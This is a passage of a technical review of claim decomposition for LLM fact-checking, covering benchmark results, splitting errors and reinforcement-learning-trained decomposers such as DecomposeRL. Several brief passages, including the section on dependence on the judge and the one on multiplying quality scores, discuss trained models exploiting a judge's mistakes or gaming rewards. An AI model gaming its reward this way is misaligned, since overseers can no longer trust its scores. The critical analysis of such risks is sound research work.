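| BingChat | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 |

Splitting claims helped AlignScore in 11 of 12 cases, MiniCheck in 3 of 12 and GPT-4o-mini in 3 of 9. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and hurt strong ones.

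The losses from decomposition are better established than the gains. AlignScore scored barely above chance (50%) on whole claims, and decomposition never added more than about five points. On WiCE with FActScore's prompt, decomposition raised its score from 54.8 to 56.9 when GPT-4o-mini split the claims, but lowered it to 52.4 when Llama 3.1 8B did. MiniCheck's loss on WiCE was much larger and hardly changed with the decomposer, scoring 71.1 with GPT-4o-mini and 70.9 with Llama.

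The F1 scores make splitting look more effective than it was. On FELM, splitting raised MiniCheck's F1 from 48.1 to about 68, but mainly because the verifier accepted more answers, whether or not they were supported. It accepted 38% of the supported answers before splitting and 77% to 81% afterwards, but it also accepted many more unsupported ones. About 54% of the FELM answers are supported, so accepting every answer would give an F1 of 70.

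GPT-4o-mini became stricter instead. On the Bing answers, FActScore's prompt produced an average of 58 sub-claims per answer, and the share of supported answers that GPT-4o-mini accepted fell from 84% to 17%. With so many sub-claims, the verifier is likely to give at least one a low score, and a single score near zero pulls down the harmonic mean.

### Four kinds of splitting error

Hu and colleagues then looked at cases where the verifier was right about the whole text but wrong after splitting. They sorted the decomposer's mistakes into four kinds:

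| Error | What the decomposer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Drops an important fact or the link between facts | The claim about cancelled French visas loses its cause |
| Ambiguity | Writes a sub-claim that is unclear on its own | "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", from a sentence about tuberculosis |
| Over-decomposition | Repeats facts or splits off trivial ones | "I am an AI language model", from a chatbot's answer about the Su-57 |
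| Alteration | Changes the meaning | A claim that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank becomes statements that they did not |

Ambiguous sub-claims mostly harm the search, but sub-claims that alter the original meaning can turn a false claim into a set of true ones, which even a perfect verifier would accept.

The researchers used GPT-4o to count the errors in each split, and human reviewers agreed with its judgement in 83 of 100 cases. FActScore's prompt caused far more over-decomposition, while VeriScore's more often left out context. Ambiguity was a bigger problem for short claims than for long answers, particularly with FActScore's prompt, because a claim with only one or two facts leaves little to split.

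Fixing the errors in the splits recovered much of the lost accuracy. GPT-4o found the faults in a split and wrote a better one, and GPT-4o-mini served as the verifier. With FActScore's splits, balanced accuracy rose from 57.9 to 67.0 on FELM and from about 50 to 56.7 on BingChat, both about two points above the scores for whole answers. On ClaimDecomp the gain was only half a point. The repair prompt also let GPT-4o return the original text unsplit, so some of the improvement may have come from splitting less often.

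Splitting every claim into the same number of parts can also make the verdict less accurate. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) compares splitting a claim into as many facts as it contains with splitting it into six fixed slots: who, what, when, where, why and how. The flexible split scored at most 7.4 points lower than prompting the model for a direct verdict, while the fixed split scored up to 27.6 points lower. A short claim doesn't contain six facts, so the fixed slots produce vague fragments.

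### Accuracy gained against noise added

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between easier judgements and extra noise. Their formulas from the previous section compare the verifier's gain in accuracy, from $A(k_o)$ on the whole claim to $A(k_d)$ on the sub-claims, with the decomposer's error $E_d$ and the error $e_r$ of each search.

If the system runs *n* searches that fail independently, splitting helps when

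$$A(k_d)(1-E_d)(1-e_r)^n > A(k_o)(1-e_r)$$

Dividing both sides by $A(k_o)$ and by everything on the left except $A(k_d)$ gives

$$\frac{A(k_d)}{A(k_o)} > \frac{1}{(1-E_d)(1-e_r)^{n-1}}$$

The left side is how much more accurate the verifier is on the sub-claims than on the whole claim. The right side is the gain in accuracy needed to offset the noise, and it grows with every extra sub-claim.

Suppose the decomposer spoils 5% of claims, each search fails 5% of the time, and each claim has four sub-claims. The right side is then 1/0.95⁴, or about 1.23. The table applies these hypothetical numbers to two hypothetical verifiers.

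| Verifier | Accuracy on whole claims | Accuracy on sub-claims | Ratio | Final accuracy, whole | Final accuracy, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 85% | 1.42 | 57% | 66% |
| Strong | 88% | 95% | 1.08 | 84% | 74% |

Splitting raises the weak verifier's accuracy by nine points and lowers the strong one's by ten. Under these assumptions, splitting cannot help a verifier that judges more than 81% of whole claims correctly, even if it makes no mistakes on sub-claims.

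A strong verifier can still benefit from decomposition if the other steps are reliable enough. If the decomposer and each search failed only 1% of the time, the strong verifier would score 87% on whole claims and 90% on split ones.

The formula also assumes that a search with the whole claim is as likely to fail as a search with a sub-claim. This is unrealistic for multi-hop claims, because a single search often misses a bridge entity's page. If searches with the whole claim failed 40% of the time and searches with a sub-claim failed 5% of the time, the strong verifier would score 53% on whole claims and 74% on split ones. Splitting would then help by finding more of the evidence, however good the verifier was.

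### Longer and shorter inputs

If the trade-off explanation is right, splitting should help more as the text gets longer. Hu and colleagues tested this in three ways. First, they lengthened each WiCE claim by adding the sentences that came before it in the Wikipedia section. Then they shortened the FELM text by cutting each segment of an answer into two short claims. The table gives MiniCheck's balanced accuracy.

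| Text | Whole | VeriScore | Claim-Split | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| WiCE, lengthened | 55.5 | 55.6 | 56.5 | 55.9 |
| FELM | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM, shortened | 62.9 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 59.8 |

Both changes went in the predicted direction. Splitting the lengthened claims no longer lowered accuracy, but raised it by at most one point. On the shortened answers, VeriScore's prompt and Claim-Split went from raising accuracy to lowering it by about one point.

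However, the researchers kept the original labels on the lengthened claims, so a claim labeled as supported kept that label even if an added sentence had no support. A verifier that correctly rejected the longer claim would then be marked wrong, which may account for part of the fall from 80.0 to 55.5.

The third experiment controlled length more carefully. The researchers joined one to nine consecutive single-sentence claims from the same Bing answer, sampled 3,000 of these combinations, and told GPT-4o to split each into an exact number of sub-claims. They counted a combination as unsupported if any sentence in it was false. The table shows F1 scores for four lengths.

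| Sentences in the text | No split | Three sub-claims | Six sub-claims | Nine sub-claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Three | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Five | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Nine | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Splitting a single sentence only made the verdicts worse. Longer texts gained from a moderate number of sub-claims but lost some or all of that gain when split further. The best number of sub-claims was usually no larger than the number of sentences, so the researchers suggest using the sentence count as an upper limit. Scores for texts of different lengths are hard to compare because longer texts are more likely to contain a false sentence, which changes the balance of labels.

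These results fit the trade-off, but the researchers did not measure either kind of noise and used text length as a stand-in for complexity. The way the system combines scores could also produce some of the pattern, since more sub-claims give the verifier more chances to reject a true text. Separating these causes would require an experiment that holds the evidence fixed.

### Matching evidence to sub-claims

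Akhter and colleagues ran such an experiment on 399 rumours posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, using news articles from within two days of each event as evidence. GPT-3.5 split the rumours into 1,169 sub-claims, which the researchers checked by hand. Three doctoral students labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified and highlighted the shortest passage that justified the label.

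Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, then judged whether each rumour was true or false. In one setup, called *evidence alignment*, it saw each sub-claim next to the passage the annotators had highlighted for it. In the other, it saw the rumour's full evidence repeated after every sub-claim. The sub-claims came with the annotators' labels, with labels Qwen3 had predicted from the full evidence, or with no labels. When Qwen3 judged whole rumours without splitting them, its macro-F1 was 0.564.

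| Evidence for each sub-claim | Correct labels | Predicted labels | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched passage | 0.627 | 0.596 | 0.549 |
| Full evidence, repeated | 0.587 | 0.434 | 0.581 |

Splitting a rumour into parts helped most when the model had both matched passages and correct labels. With correct labels but the full evidence repeated for each part, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. With predicted labels and repeated evidence, the score fell well below the score for checking the rumour whole.

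Without labels, matched passages scored lower than the repeated evidence and slightly lower than no splitting. A short passage may omit context that the model needs to combine the parts, and a correct label makes up for this by supplying the conclusion to draw from each passage.

The score of 0.627 is an upper bound for this model and setup because people had already found the passage for each sub-claim and judged whether the sub-claim was true. The model only had to combine their answers. A real system would have to do those steps itself and would make mistakes. The bound is still low, probably in part because a third of the sub-claims were unverified and the model had to call the rumour true or false anyway.

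The test with predicted labels, which scored 0.596, was not fully realistic because the model still received passages that people had chosen. Its 0.03 lead over checking whole rumours could also easily be chance. The researchers dropped the rumours whose own label was "unverified", which left about 274 for the main comparison. The runs with predicted labels appear to have used only a held-out portion, with about 55 true or false rumours, and their scores varied by about 0.04 between runs.

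Results on two other datasets, which have no matched passages or sub-claim labels, agree with those for repeated evidence. Adding sub-claims lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, a dataset covering many subjects. On 163 claims about COVID, it fell from 0.737 to 0.725, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Wrong labels and missing labels

A wrong label on a sub-claim affects the final verdict differently from an abstention, where the verifier answers "unverified". Suppose the *Interstellar* claim were true but the search found nothing about Nolan's birthplace. Marking that sub-claim "false" would give the final model a reason to reject the whole claim, whereas with "unverified" the model can still consider the rest of the evidence.

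Akhter and colleagues compared Qwen3 with a much smaller graph neural network, a model that represents tweets and news articles as linked points. On the 240 test sub-claims, the two behaved quite differently:

| Measure | Qwen3-14B | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 on sub-claims | 0.569 | 0.458 |
| Share labelled "unverified" | 15.8% | 35.0% |
| Share labelled "false" | 24.2% | 5.4% |
| "False" labels that were correct | 27.6% | 15.4% |
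| False sub-claims found | 31.4% | 3.9% |
| Macro-F1 on rumours, matched passages | 0.596 | 0.584 |

Going by these percentages, Qwen3 wrongly labelled about 42 sub-claims false, while the graph network did so for only about 11. The graph network was much worse at labelling sub-claims overall, yet its labels led to almost the same verdicts on the rumours. The researchers conclude that a cautious verifier does less harm to the final verdict than a bold one.

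The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The graph network's score on rumours varied by 0.12 between runs, ten times the gap between the two models. With repeated evidence, abstaining helped it little, and it scored 0.442 to Qwen3's 0.434. It also found hardly any false sub-claims. This is a serious weakness in a fact-checker because, although abstaining does less harm than a wrong label, only a correct "false" label can expose the error in a claim.

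### Newer verifiers

All the verifiers in the experiments above date from 2025 or earlier. If splitting helps mainly when the verifier is weak, it should become less useful as models improve. Tests from 2026 show that a cheap verifier can still gain a lot from splitting, but they give less direct evidence about strong verifiers.

The clearest test is *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which checks comments from peer reviews against the paper under review. Its benchmark has 9,267 comments on 217 papers. In one comment, a reviewer complains that the researchers tested their method only on the language model Gopher, although the paper also reports results with another model. GPT-5.5 first rewrites each comment as up to six explicit statements, without seeing the paper. Jev, a cheap model that returns only the probability that a statement is true, then checks each statement against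 the paper. The lowest probability becomes the comment's score.

The table shows how often a system scores a randomly chosen wrong comment lower than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.5 used medium reasoning effort in both roles.

| System | Language processing | Machine learning | Natural sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole comment | 63.2 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
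| Jev, whole comment | 49.9 | 61.2 | 58.7 |
| Jev, split comment | 63.0 | 68.7 | 67.5 |

Splitting brought Jev, the cheap verifier, up to GPT-5.5's level at about half the cost. Four models of this kind from different providers came within one point of GPT-5.5 when they checked the split comments, so the result did not depend on Jev alone. Jev was also as accurate as GPT-5.5 on single statements that human annotators had written out from the comments, which suggests that its difficulty with whole comments was working out what they assert. A cheap verifier may therefore need splitting most when a text implies its assertions without stating them, as reviewers' questions often do. The test shows that splitting with a cheap verifier can replace an expensive one, but even the best scores are modest, so it remains unclear whether splitting could improve a more accurate verifier.

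Newer models can also do better with less finely split claims. *MedSNIP* (2026) compares "snippets", which preserve more of the original structure, with medical claims that experts had split into single facts. The experiment paired six decomposers with six verifiers. With GPT-5.4 as the verifier, snippets raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.11, and the gain was statistically significant for five of the six decomposers. The only significant losses occurred with Llama 3.3 70B, and the other four verifiers showed no clear difference. The choice of verifier thus mattered more than the choice of decomposer. Both conditions used split claims, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 needed the claims split at all.

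A strong model can also split a text into claims and check them in a single prompt, without separate checks. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on question answering, not fact-checking. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite compared answers with a reference, either by listing the answer's claims first or by judging the answer as a whole.

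On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, listing the claims raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3.3 points, with a clear gain for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash Lite. On ASQA, where the flawed answers are incomplete, it lowered accuracy by 7 to 16 points. A list of an answer's claims doesn't show what the answer leaves out. Checking a claim is closer to the TruthfulQA task, so the small gains there are more relevant. However, the supported answers in both tests were exact copies of the reference, which made them easy to recognise.

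Zhang's test and the one by Song, Yan and colleagues both gave the verifier the text it needed, so neither measures how much splitting a claim helps a current model search for evidence. They don't test evidence alignment either. Akhter and colleagues based their findings on Qwen3-14B after Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 could not handle the structured prompts. A stronger model might sort the passages itself, so matching them to the sub-claims beforehand would matter less.

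## Training models to decompose claims

A decomposition prompt gives the same instructions whichever verifier checks the result, so it cannot adjust to what that verifier handles well. Researchers can instead train the decomposer with reinforcement learning, which they also use to teach models to search. The decomposer splits a claim, the verifier judges the parts, and the decomposer receives a reward if the verdict is right.

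Most of these systems use GRPO, the training method that compares several attempts at the same task. They usually sample eight attempts per claim and score each one against the group:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

If the eight attempts earn 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, an attempt that earns 5 has an advantage of 2 and one that earns 3.5 has an advantage of −1. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from a claim that is always easy or always too hard.

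### Choosing how finely to split

The best size for a sub-claim depends on the verifier. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) merged single facts into claims of two, four, eight and sixteen facts and measured several verifiers' confidence at each size. They defined confidence as the gap between the probabilities a verifier gives to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was most confident about single facts, and a smaller T5 model about claims with four facts.

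The *dynamic decomposition* method trains a policy with only 4.73 million parameters. For each sub-claim in turn, the policy decides whether to split it in two or leave it alone. If it decides to split, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model writes the two new sub-claims. The process ends when the policy has left every remaining sub-claim alone.

The reward is the change in the verifier's confidence after a claim is split. Confidence is the difference between the probabilities that the claim is true and that it is false. Suppose the verifier gives a claim a 60% chance of being true and a 40% chance of being false, so its confidence is 0.2. After a split, it gives one half a 90% chance of being true and the other a 25% chance. Its confidence in the halves is 0.8 and 0.5, or 0.65 on average, so the split earns 0.45. The policy trains with PPO, which is older than GRPO and uses a second model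 to predict the expected reward.

This reward needs no labels for the sub-claims, but it doesn't measure whether the verdicts are right. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between confidence and accuracy before training, and used confidence as a proxy for accuracy. The table averages their results over three ways of prompting the verifier. The claims come from biographies written by two chatbots, and the "fixed prompts" columns average the results of four decomposition prompts.

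| Claims | Confidence, fixed prompts | Confidence, dynamic | Accuracy, fixed prompts | Accuracy, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, two facts | 0.59 | 0.67 | 34% | 51% |
| Perplexity, four facts | 0.61 | 0.67 | 43% | 52% |
| ChatGPT, two facts | 0.59 | 0.68 | 65% | 63% |
| ChatGPT, four facts | 0.61 | 0.68 | 83% | 64% |

Confidence rose everywhere, but accuracy rose only on the Perplexity claims and fell by an average of about 11 points on the ChatGPT claims. Lu and colleagues describe this as a negligible improvement and attribute it to a verifier too weak for harder claims.

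A simpler explanation is that the policy made the system accept more claims. In one set-up, all four fixed prompts scored exactly 83.5% on the four-fact ChatGPT claims, which suggests that the verifier rejected every claim under each prompt and that 83.5% of the claims are false. Dynamic decomposition tends to produce fewer sub-claims, so there are fewer chances for one to fail and make the strict rule reject the whole claim. Accepting more claims helps on the Perplexity claims, most of which seem to be true, and hurts on the ChatGPT claims.

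A later test by Magomere and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They ran dynamic decomposition on whole chatbot answers and got an average of 1.7 sub-claims per input. Among the Bing answers, the system accepted 94% of the supported ones but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones.

### Rewarding the quality of the split

Magomere and colleagues trained the decomposer itself, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, to write better sub-claims. It first learned to imitate about 13,700 splits written by the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. GRPO then trained it on 2,300 labelled passages from chatbot biographies, with three rewards of equal weight:

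- **Format:** the output has the required layout and a readable list of sub-claims.
- **Verifier:** the verifier's scores for the sub-claims agree with the label of the original passage.
- **Checklist:** a larger language model, acting as a judge, checks whether each sub-claim is verifiable, names its subjects clearly, keeps the necessary qualifiers and adds nothing.

The verifier reward gives partial credit. The system searches for evidence on each sub-claim, and the verifier returns a probability that the evidence supports it. The reward is

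$$1 - (\bar{p} - y)^2$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities and $y$ is 1 if the original is supported and 0 if not. Suppose the verifier scores every true part of a false claim at 0.9 and the false part at 0.1. With two sub-claims, $\bar{p}$ is 0.30 and the reward is 0.91. With five, $\bar{p}$ is 0.58 and the reward is only 0.66, although the verifier found the error both times.

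That may be one reason training with the verifier reward led to coarser splits. The table gives F1 scores on sentences from Perplexity biographies, which resemble the training data, and on FELM, which contains ChatGPT answers to general questions.

| Training | Sub-claims, biographies | F1, biographies | Sub-claims, FELM | F1, FELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 67.5 | 5.1 | 68.6 |
| Imitation only | 2.3 | 71.6 | 5.0 | 66.4 |
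| Format and verifier rewards, no imitation | 1.5 | 72.7 | 3.4 | 64.9 |
| Imitation and all three rewards | 2.4 | 73.2 | 5.2 | 67.2 |

Aligning the decomposer with the verifier worked well on text similar to the training data but badly on other text. The checklist and imitation recovered most of the loss on FELM, but the untrained model still scored highest there. Imitation also produced most of the full system's gain on biographies, and the rewards added 1.6 points.

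Across six test settings, the trained decomposer reached a balanced accuracy of 71.4, compared with 68.5 for the same model and prompt without training and 70.5 for the 405-billion-parameter model. The paper's headline figure is a macro-F1 of 71.75, but some of the F1 scores used to calculate it cannot be averages over both classes. On the Bing answers, dynamic decomposition catches 8% of unsupported answers, which limits its macro-F1 to at most 56, but the paper reports 67.6.

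Four of the six settings use biographies from the same source as the training data, and the gain on those was about 4.4 points. On FELM, balanced accuracy rose only from 56.3 to 56.4.

### Learning which questions to ask

Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, trained a single 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to check a claim against a document it is given. The model writes a question, answers it from the document, and repeats this until it can give a verdict of "supported" or "refuted".

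They began with about 155,000 claims from 14 datasets and kept 5,464. Among other filters, they used MiniCheck to remove claims that it judged correctly with high confidence, which are probably too easy, and claims that it confidently got wrong, which may have the wrong label. Seven rewards, simply added together, then guided the training:

| Reward | What earns it | What scores it |
|---|---|---|
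| Format | Questions, answers and verdict in the required layout | A program |
| Verdict | The right final verdict | A program |
| Question count | About as many questions as GPT-5-mini wrote for the claim | A program |
| Diversity | Questions that differ from one another | An embedding model |
| Coverage | Answers from which a judge can reach the right verdict without the document | A judge |
| Necessity | Answers that the judge needs for the right verdict | A judge |
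| Joint quality | Questions that are answerable and cover one point, with correct answers | A judge |

The judge is Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters. The correct label affects the verdict, coverage and necessity rewards, so a model that reaches the correct verdict with irrelevant questions gets a lower reward than one whose answers justify the verdict.

### Testing a question by removing it

At first, Roy Dipta and colleagues asked the judge how relevant each question was, but it scored almost every question at about 0.9. The necessity reward measures each question's effect instead. The judge gives a verdict from all the answers, then gives another with one answer removed:

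| Verdict with all answers | Verdict without this one | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1, necessary |
| Right | Right | +½, redundant |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0, neutral |
| Wrong | Right | −1, harmful |

Suppose the model asks three questions about the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada. If the judge relies only on the answers, it refutes the claim, which is right. Removing one answer at a time gives:

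| Answer removed | Judge's new verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| James Cameron was born in Canada | Refuted | +½ |
| Christopher Nolan directed *Interstellar* | Not enough information | +1 |
| Christopher Nolan was born in London | Not enough information | +1 |

The reward for the whole set is the lowest score, +½. Dropping the question about Cameron would raise the reward to +1, because one false part is enough to refute a claim. If Nolan had been born in Canada, the claim would be true and all three answers would be necessary. The question-count reward limits this incentive to ask fewer questions. If GPT-5-mini wrote three questions, asking only two lowers that reward from 1 to 0.67.

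Now suppose the model also asks, "Was the director of *Interstellar* born in Canada?" and wrongly answers yes, which leads the judge to accept the claim. Removing that answer corrects the verdict, so it scores −1. Removing any one of the other three answers does not change the verdict, so each scores 0. The lowest score is −1, while the average would be only −0.25.

Roy Dipta and colleagues chose the lowest score so that several necessary questions could not offset a harmful one. Under their rules, a set cannot contain both kinds, because a question can be necessary only if the full set gives the right verdict and harmful only if it gives the wrong one. The choice still matters because an average would let neutral questions dilute the penalty for a harmful one.

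The judge may also have learned the answers in training. A model of its size has probably learned who directed *Interstellar*, so removing that answer might not change its verdict, and a necessary question would then score only +½.

### Why the quality scores are multiplied

The joint quality reward is the product of three scores for each question, averaged over all the questions. The first score is 1 if the document fully answers the question and 0 if not. The second is the share of five yes-or-no checks that the question passes, such as whether it asks about only one thing. The third is 1 if the answer agrees with the document and 0 if not.

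| Question and answer | Answerable | Single point | Correct | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear question, right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear question, wrong answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Two questions in one, right answer | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.87 |

If the reward were an average of the scores, a model could earn two-thirds of it by asking neat questions and answering them wrongly. Multiplying the scores prevents this, because a zero on any one of them makes the whole reward zero.

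The model may also answer "I don't know", in which case the system leaves out the third score to avoid penalizing an honest answer. But if the document lacks the information, the first score is 0, which makes the product 0, the same as for an invented answer. The rule helps only when the judge decides that the document contains the answer, so this reward does not encourage the model to report missing evidence.

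### Comparison with direct verdicts

The table gives balanced accuracy. "Familiar" is the average across nine test sets, including HoVer, from sources that also supplied training claims. Decomposed Prompting and Self-Ask prompt a model to split the task into sub-questions.

| System | Parameters | Familiar | HoVer | CoverBench | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, direct verdict | 7 billion | 83.7 | 71.0 | 52.5 | 74.9 |
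| Qwen2.5, step-by-step reasoning | 7 billion | 83.3 | 70.9 | 59.7 | 77.2 |
| MiniCheck, direct verdict | 7 billion | 80.5 | 73.8 | 54.6 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5, Decomposed Prompting | 7 billion | 81.9 | 69.0 | 55.3 | 76.2 |
| DecomposeRL | 7 billion | 86.3 | 76.4 | 62.5 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5, Decomposed Prompting | 32 billion | 86.5 | 76.2 | 64.2 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Self-Ask | Not public | 86.8 | 76.7 | 68.6 | 78.9 |

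Without training, the 7-billion-parameter model was less accurate on familiar data when it decomposed claims than when it gave a direct verdict. After DecomposeRL training, decomposition beat the direct verdict by 2.6 points, and the model nearly matched one more than four times its size. Of the nine familiar test sets, the two with the largest gains over the direct verdict were multi-hop datasets, HoVer (5.4 points) and EX-FEVER (4.9 points).

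These results don't show that asking questions caused the gain. DecomposeRL was trained on claims from the same sources as the nine familiar test sets, while the Qwen2.5 models it was compared with were only prompted. The results lack a comparison with the same model trained on the same 5,464 claims to give a verdict without asking questions.

DecomposeRL's reported average of 69.8 on unfamiliar data combines CoverBench and LLM-AggreFact. The paper says neither was used in training, but it also lists 1,069 training claims from LLM-AggreFact, more than from any other dataset. On LLM-AggreFact, DecomposeRL scored slightly below step-by-step reasoning and 3.3 points below MiniCheck.

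On the remaining benchmark, CoverBench, it led step-by-step reasoning by 2.8 points, but scores there vary a lot between training runs. When Roy Dipta and colleagues gave the model the true labels for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100% of the claims, it scored 60.6, 58.1, 54.3, 54.4 and 62.5. They think mixed training signals lowered the middle scores, but they ran each version only once, so chance could explain some of the variation.

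The tests of the individual rewards have the same problem. Removing the necessity reward lowered the CoverBench score from 62.5 to 53.9, the largest drop from removing any reward, but the familiar average fell by only 0.1.

Training with few labels worked fairly well. For a claim without a label, the system drops the verdict reward and uses the majority verdict of the eight attempts as the right answer for the coverage reward. With labels for 10% of claims, the familiar average was 84.6, still above every other 7-billion-parameter system. But the scores on HoVer (70.4) and EX-FEVER (82.6) were no better than those from asking for a verdict directly, so the multi-hop gains seem to depend on having labels.

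### Which systems search for evidence

DecomposeRL is given its evidence, so its results measure how well it reads a document. Two other systems from 2026 learn to write questions, which they then use to search for evidence.

ProFact, the system in *From Verdict to Process*, rewards models for writing questions and answers that share words with the AVeriTeC annotators' and for reaching the right verdict. With only the verdict reward, accuracy on AVeriTeC fell by 3.6 to 7.4 points, depending on the model, to between 62.8% and 66.0%. Always answering "refuted" would score 61%. The verdict reward alone taught the models little, probably because it doesn't identify which question or search was at fault. The AVeriTeC score, which also requires the evidence to resemble the annotators', fell by 7 to 17 points, but the full reward trains the models directly on that resemblance.

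*DeLIVeR* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write four to eight questions, which the system uses to search a *knowledge graph*, a network of facts stored as subject, relation and object. A separate verifier, which training leaves unchanged, gives the verdict. On FEVER, the system's F1 was 84.6, against 75.2 for the best competing method. However, GPT-4 built the graph from each dataset's own evidence, so the search was much easier than an open one. Variety of question types also makes up 60% of the reward. The experiments don't include the same model without this training, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from training.

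| System | What training changes | Evidence | Rewards scored by a language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic decomposition | Whether to split again | Retrieved passages in one set-up, none in two | None |
| Magomere and colleagues' decomposer | The sub-claims | Wikipedia or Google search for each sub-claim | 1 of 3 |
| DecomposeRL | Questions, answers and verdict | Supplied | 3 of 7 |
| ProFact | Questions, searches, answers and verdict | Search of a prepared collection | None |
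| DeLIVeR | Questions | Search of a graph built from the dataset's evidence | 1 of 3 |

None of these systems was tested on multi-hop claims with open search, so the experiments don't show whether training helps a decomposer find bridge entities.

### Dependence on the judge

A model trained against a judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Roy Dipta and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They say the judge scores five of the seven rewards, although their description of the rewards has it scoring only three. They note that the other rewards limit the problem and that the system doesn't use the judge after training.

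The judge also uses most of the computing time. Replacing it with eight small classifiers cut training from 240 GPU-hours to 48 and lowered the familiar average by only 0.5 points. This comparison doesn't test the judge's reliability, because the classifiers were trained on its earlier decisions and would tend to repeat its errors.

### Does a trained decomposer work with another verifier?

Magomere and colleagues paired their decomposer with ClearCheck, a verifier that was not used in the decomposer's training. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the six test settings.

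| Verifier | Untrained decomposer | Trained decomposer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, used in training | 68.5 | 71.4 | 2.9 |
| ClearCheck, new | 62.1 | 66.4 | 4.3 |

The gain was at least as large with the new verifier, so much of what the decomposer learned seems to be how to write better sub-claims in general, not how to suit one verifier. But the trained decomposer did worse with ClearCheck in two of the six settings. On the Bing answers, which it split into about 30 sub-claims each, ClearCheck rejected too many of them and F1 was only 18.7.

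### Errors that remain

When a system has to search for evidence, many of the remaining errors come from the evidence it finds. Nguyen and colleagues examined 200 wrong verdicts on PolitiFact claims. In 48% of them, the retrieved evidence did not match the questions, and in 34%, the questions missed an important part of the claim. Some errors fell into more than one category.

Trained decomposers still leave some claims too coarse. One biography said that Frederick Howard Taylor attended the Royal College of Surgeons, where he received three high honours in his postgraduate studies. Magomere and colleagues' decomposer kept this as a single sub-claim. The verifier had evidence that he was a Fellow of the college and had received three high honours, but not that he had studied there, and it accepted the whole statement. Magomere and colleagues consider the "not supported" label for this example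 debatable, but they list accepting composite claims on partial evidence as a recurring error.

Better splitting cannot fix every mistake. Another text said that the footballer Mauro Icardi was on loan from Paris Saint-Germain and the Argentina national team. The decomposer correctly put the national team in its own sub-claim, but the verifier accepted that sub-claim, even though national teams do not loan out players.

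DecomposeRL can also contradict itself. In one example, it checked the false claim that three of the top five earners on golf's 2001 PGA Tour were American. The table it received showed four. The model counted three, leaving out Davis Love III, then listed all five golfers, including Love, in its next answer. It still accepted the claim, with a confidence of 0.998. None of the seven rewards checks whether the answers agree with one another.
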